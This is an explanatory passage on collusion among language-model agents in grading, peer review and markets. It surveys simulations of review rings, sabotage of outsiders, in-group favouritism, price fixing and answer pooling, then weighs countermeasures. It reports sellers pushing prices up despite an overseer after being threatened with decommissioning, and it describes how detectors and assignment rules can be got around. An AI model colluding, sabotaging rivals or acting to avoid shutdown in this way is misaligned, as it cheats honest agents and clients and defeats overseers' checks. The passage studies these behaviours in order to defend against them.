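In the software team, a partner's false mark is worth 16.7 points on a 100-point job. Suppose marking takes no effort and the client fines an agent 50 points for each false mark it catches. With a weight of 0.9, the deal lasts unless the client catches more than 30% of false marks. If the two agents rarely work together and the weight is 0.2, catching 7% is enough to end the deal. Reshuffling teams between jobs therefore makes a deal harder to keep.

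Language models reduce the effort term. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 68% of reviewers could sustain a deal when they wrote reviews by hand, and 92% could when a model helped. Two agents with the same owner don't need a deal, because the owner collects both payments and its share rises from 50% to 83.3%.

### Review rings among language models

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated conferences in which every agent was both an author and a reviewer. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the top 27% were accepted. Members of a ring could give one another's papers the top score, and reviewers could sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two levels too low. The software audited 1% of dishonest reviews and suspended those reviewers for two rounds.

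In most runs, a simple program made each agent's decisions, but in 90 runs language models made them. Those 90 runs had 50 agents each, and the ones with collusion had two rings of five agents. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to sabotage a paper when every agent could submit the same number of papers.

| Model | Outside a ring | In a ring, told to help the ring | In a ring, told to count only its own papers |
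|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Ring members have a reason to sabotage outsiders. Each rejected rival frees a place that any member's paper might take, so in a ring of five, one act of sabotage is worth five times as much to an agent that counts the whole ring's acceptances as to one that counts only its own. This incentive can't explain the results in the last column, where members had no reason to count the others' papers. Under the same instruction, the simple program sabotaged slightly less inside rings than outside them. Membership itself seems to have led the language models to sabotage outsiders more.

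Ring members also gave allies the top score about 95% of the time. But the prompts told them they belonged to an alliance and listed the dishonest scores as options, so these results don't show that models would form rings unprompted. When DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies, they accepted about a fifth of proposals and ended up with about two allies each.

Collusion alone had no clear effect on the total quality of DeepSeek agents' accepted papers. When sabotage was possible, total quality usually rose, perhaps because authors submitted more often.

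Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, also found that the harm fell mainly on individuals. They told some language-model reviewers to collude in rings of two or three and let them bid for papers. A partner reviewed 72% to 77% of the papers the rings targeted, compared with 28% to 30% under honest bidding. Partners scored those papers about two points higher out of ten than honest reviewers did. Yet the 30 top-scoring papers included 22 or 23 of the 30 best, as under honest reviewing. A client that tracks only average quality could easily miss a ring that takes credit from particular agents.

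### Why agents favour their own group

Agents may also favour one another without agreeing to do so. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

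When agents lost nothing by giving points away, a group name alone produced about 6 points of favouritism in the twelve models that responded strongly to it. When agents could keep the points, this fell to about 2. The history of earlier rounds then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented histories. The table shows how many more points agents gave to a member of their own group than to a member of the other group.

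| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Each group had favoured the other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. A grader that can see past marks might therefore join in mutual praise without agreeing to it. Hiding only the individual identities made little difference, but hiding the group names as well reduced favouritism to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

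A good individual record can also outweigh group loyalty. When the outsider had been generous to the agent and the member of its own group had been stingy, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. The models were dividing points in a game, so these effects may be weaker when the grader has real work to judge.

The tendency to conform also makes honest teammates less reliable as informers. Agents could give up a point to publicly disavow a group member who had cheated, and nearly all did. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that disavowed the cheater fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3.

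### Copies that never communicate

Identical models can coordinate without communicating because the same prompt tends to produce the same choice. When GPT-6 Astra played with copies of itself, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so the copies saw little or no favouritism to imitate. As the table shows, the same model favoured its own group when the history contained such favouritism. If its opening moves had been biased, the copies might have settled on favouritism just as easily.

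This also weakens the argument that one-off deals collapse, which compares an agent's options while holding its partner's mark fixed. If the coder and the tester are copies that always choose alike, either both mark honestly or both inflate, and inflating pays each of them 16.7 points more, minus any penalty. Training that rewarded both for their combined pay would also push them towards inflating. A client might mistake the matching marks for independent confirmation, as with two testers that call every file good without opening it.

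### Fixing prices and pooling answers

When agents trade credit, they take money from honest teammates, but the client's bill stays the same. In price collusion, sellers coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level, so buyers pay more. Each seller can win sales by undercutting the others, which gives price collusion a weakness that credit trading lacks.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with five sellers and five buyers. Each item cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at $90. GPT-4.1 sellers asked for more when they could exchange messages. Their average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the margins of error overlap. They earned less in total with messages, perhaps because high prices led to fewer sales.

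An overseer that checked the sellers' messages for collusion lowered the average price to $86.24. When the sellers were also told in their prompts that they would be decommissioned if their profit margins were too low, the price rose to $96.16 despite the overseer. The average price was $91.44 with only GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with only Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and $89.37 with a mix of both. Using different models as graders may therefore dilute collusion without removing it.

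Agents can also undermine credit assignment by sharing work. The Nightingale Collective (2026) reported on its site, collusion.wiki, that agents in a web-search task had pooled their answers, so each agent's score no longer measured its own work.

### Choosing who grades whom

A client can make trades harder by picking graders at random from a large pool. If it picks R graders for an agent from a pool of A agents, and the agent has m allies, the expected number of allies among the graders is

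R × m / (A − 1)

When an agent's graders are drawn at random from the other agents, its chance of getting at least one ally as a grader is at most the expected number of allies among its graders. In a team of four, an agent with one ally and one grader has a 33% chance of being graded by that ally. In a pool of 1,000, an agent with one ally and four graders has a 0.4% chance.

This protection disappears if agents can influence which work they grade. Li and colleagues used the simple program to measure the share of a ring's papers that were accepted only because of an ally's score. The table shows their results for a pool of 10,000 reviewers.

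| How the conference assigns reviewers | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| Grants 10% of allies' bids | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| Grants 30% of allies' bids | 29.2% | 71.0% |

When reviewers could bid on papers, a larger pool didn't help. To keep the chance of getting an ally as a reviewer below 10% for a ring of 20, the conference could grant no more than 0.55% of allies' bids.

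Xing and Brian point out that random assignment also makes it harder for partners to check on each other. A partner who never reviews an agent's paper may have broken the deal or may just have been unlucky. If a bid succeeds 60% of the time, four misses in a row are suspicious, since an honest partner would have less than a 3% chance of missing all four. If it succeeds 10% of the time, it takes 29 misses in a row before an honest partner's chance of missing them all drops below 5%, and in the meantime a cheat can go on collecting favours without returning them.

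Randomly assigned graders know less about the work. Xing and Brian cite earlier research that put the loss in match quality at 5% to 15%. Random assignment also offers little protection against an owner with many agents. An owner that runs a tenth of the agents in a large pool has a 34% chance that at least one of four random graders is its own.

Separate grading pools go further by preventing agents from grading the agents that grade them. If two pools grade each other, an agent in one can still trade marks with an agent in the other. Having three pools grade in a circle prevents direct swaps, but three agents, one from each pool, can still form a ring. Dedicated graders that do none of the work have no credit to trade, but the client has to pay them, and they can still take bribes or share an owner with a worker. They also know less than teammates about who did what.

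Choosing graders for their past success can give them an advantage if they still compete with the agents they grade. When Li and colleagues let only authors with accepted papers review, those who were eligible at the start had almost no advantage under honest reviewing. When reviewers could sabotage papers, the initially eligible authors got 0.316 papers accepted per round, compared with 0.287 for everyone else.

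### Limiting mutual marks

The client could ban swaps or limit how many points one agent can give another. The table shows the four agents' shares of the pay, in percent. In the third row, the coder gives all its points to the tester, the tester to the planner, and the planner to the coder.

| Marks and rule | Coder | Tester | Planner | Reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest equal marks | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
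| Coder and tester swap, no limits | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Swaps banned, three agents form a circle | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Coder and tester swap, at most 50 points per mark | 29.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Coder and tester swap, only each agent's middle mark counts | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Banning swaps still leaves the reviewer with nothing if the other three form a circle. Real conferences face the same problem, because three reviewers can form a ring to get around a ban on pairs reviewing each other's papers. According to Zhou and colleagues, the organisers of AAAI-27, a large AI conference, introduced such a ban after finding signs of coordinated bidding.

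The 50-point limit reduces the gain per swap from 16.7 points to 4.2. But it also prevents any agent from receiving more than 37.5% of the pay, even one that did nearly all the work.

Ignoring extreme marks can backfire in a small team. In the last row, the ring gives the planner two of its three marks, both zero, so the middle mark is also zero. The method works better when most graders are honest. In Li and colleagues' simulation with pools of 50, dropping the highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a ring's advantage.

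Another experiment limited how many allies an agent could have. In pools of 100, collusion reduced the total quality of accepted papers by 0.6% with a limit of five allies, 16% with a limit of 50, and 35% with no limit. The detector used in these runs flagged about 324 pairs each time, so detection alone didn't prevent the damage. A real client can't see alliances, so it would have to limit how often two agents grade each other. That would exclude some honest graders who know the work best.

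### Catching false marks

A client can check agents' marks by including jobs where it already knows who did what, such as one where the tester did nothing. Preparing these jobs costs money, so the client can check only some marks and needs larger penalties to compensate, as with the test items suggested for Bittensor. If it catches 1% of false marks, the penalty must exceed 1,670 points to outweigh a gain of 16.7 points. The checks fail if agents recognise the test jobs, or if they exaggerate only where the right division is debatable.

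Statistical tests check scores for suspicious patterns. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, remove a suspected group's scores, measure how much worse its members' papers do, and compare the change with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. This applies the idea behind leave-one-out credit to graders. Two further tests look for groups that mark down outsiders and for unusual disagreement between reviewers.

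The tests were tried on data from a conference with 2,594 papers, with artificial rings added. Together, they reliably caught most kinds of ring with about 20 or more members, and each test wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest groups. The tests need an honest majority, because a ring that formed the majority would determine what looks normal.

Small teams provide too little data for such tests. Suppose the client leaves out the coder's and the tester's marks and recalculates the software team's shares from the average of each agent's remaining marks. The pair's combined share falls from 83.3% to 50%, a bigger fall than the same test gives for any other pair. But a team of four has only six pairs, and one of them will usually show the biggest fall even if everyone is honest, so the client would need evidence from many jobs. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among 20 honest agents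 there are 190 pairs, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about two of them.

Tests on bids are weaker still. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added rings of ten whose members bid on all of one another's papers. The best detector's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31%. In one dataset, colluders could be assigned up to 30% of their partners' papers undetected.

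Honest experts in the same field also bid on one another's papers. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, one detector flagged 89 reviewers, including 16 of the 18 colluders. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders, but missed the other 15. A client could use such a list to decide whose marks to check, but withholding pay on that evidence alone would be risky.

Reading the agents' messages can also mislead. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often wrote messages planning to collude but didn't act on the plan. It therefore also measures how far the team's result falls below the best the team could achieve by cooperating. That measure can reveal collusion that damages the work, but it would miss the swap between the coder and the tester, since the job still scores 100.
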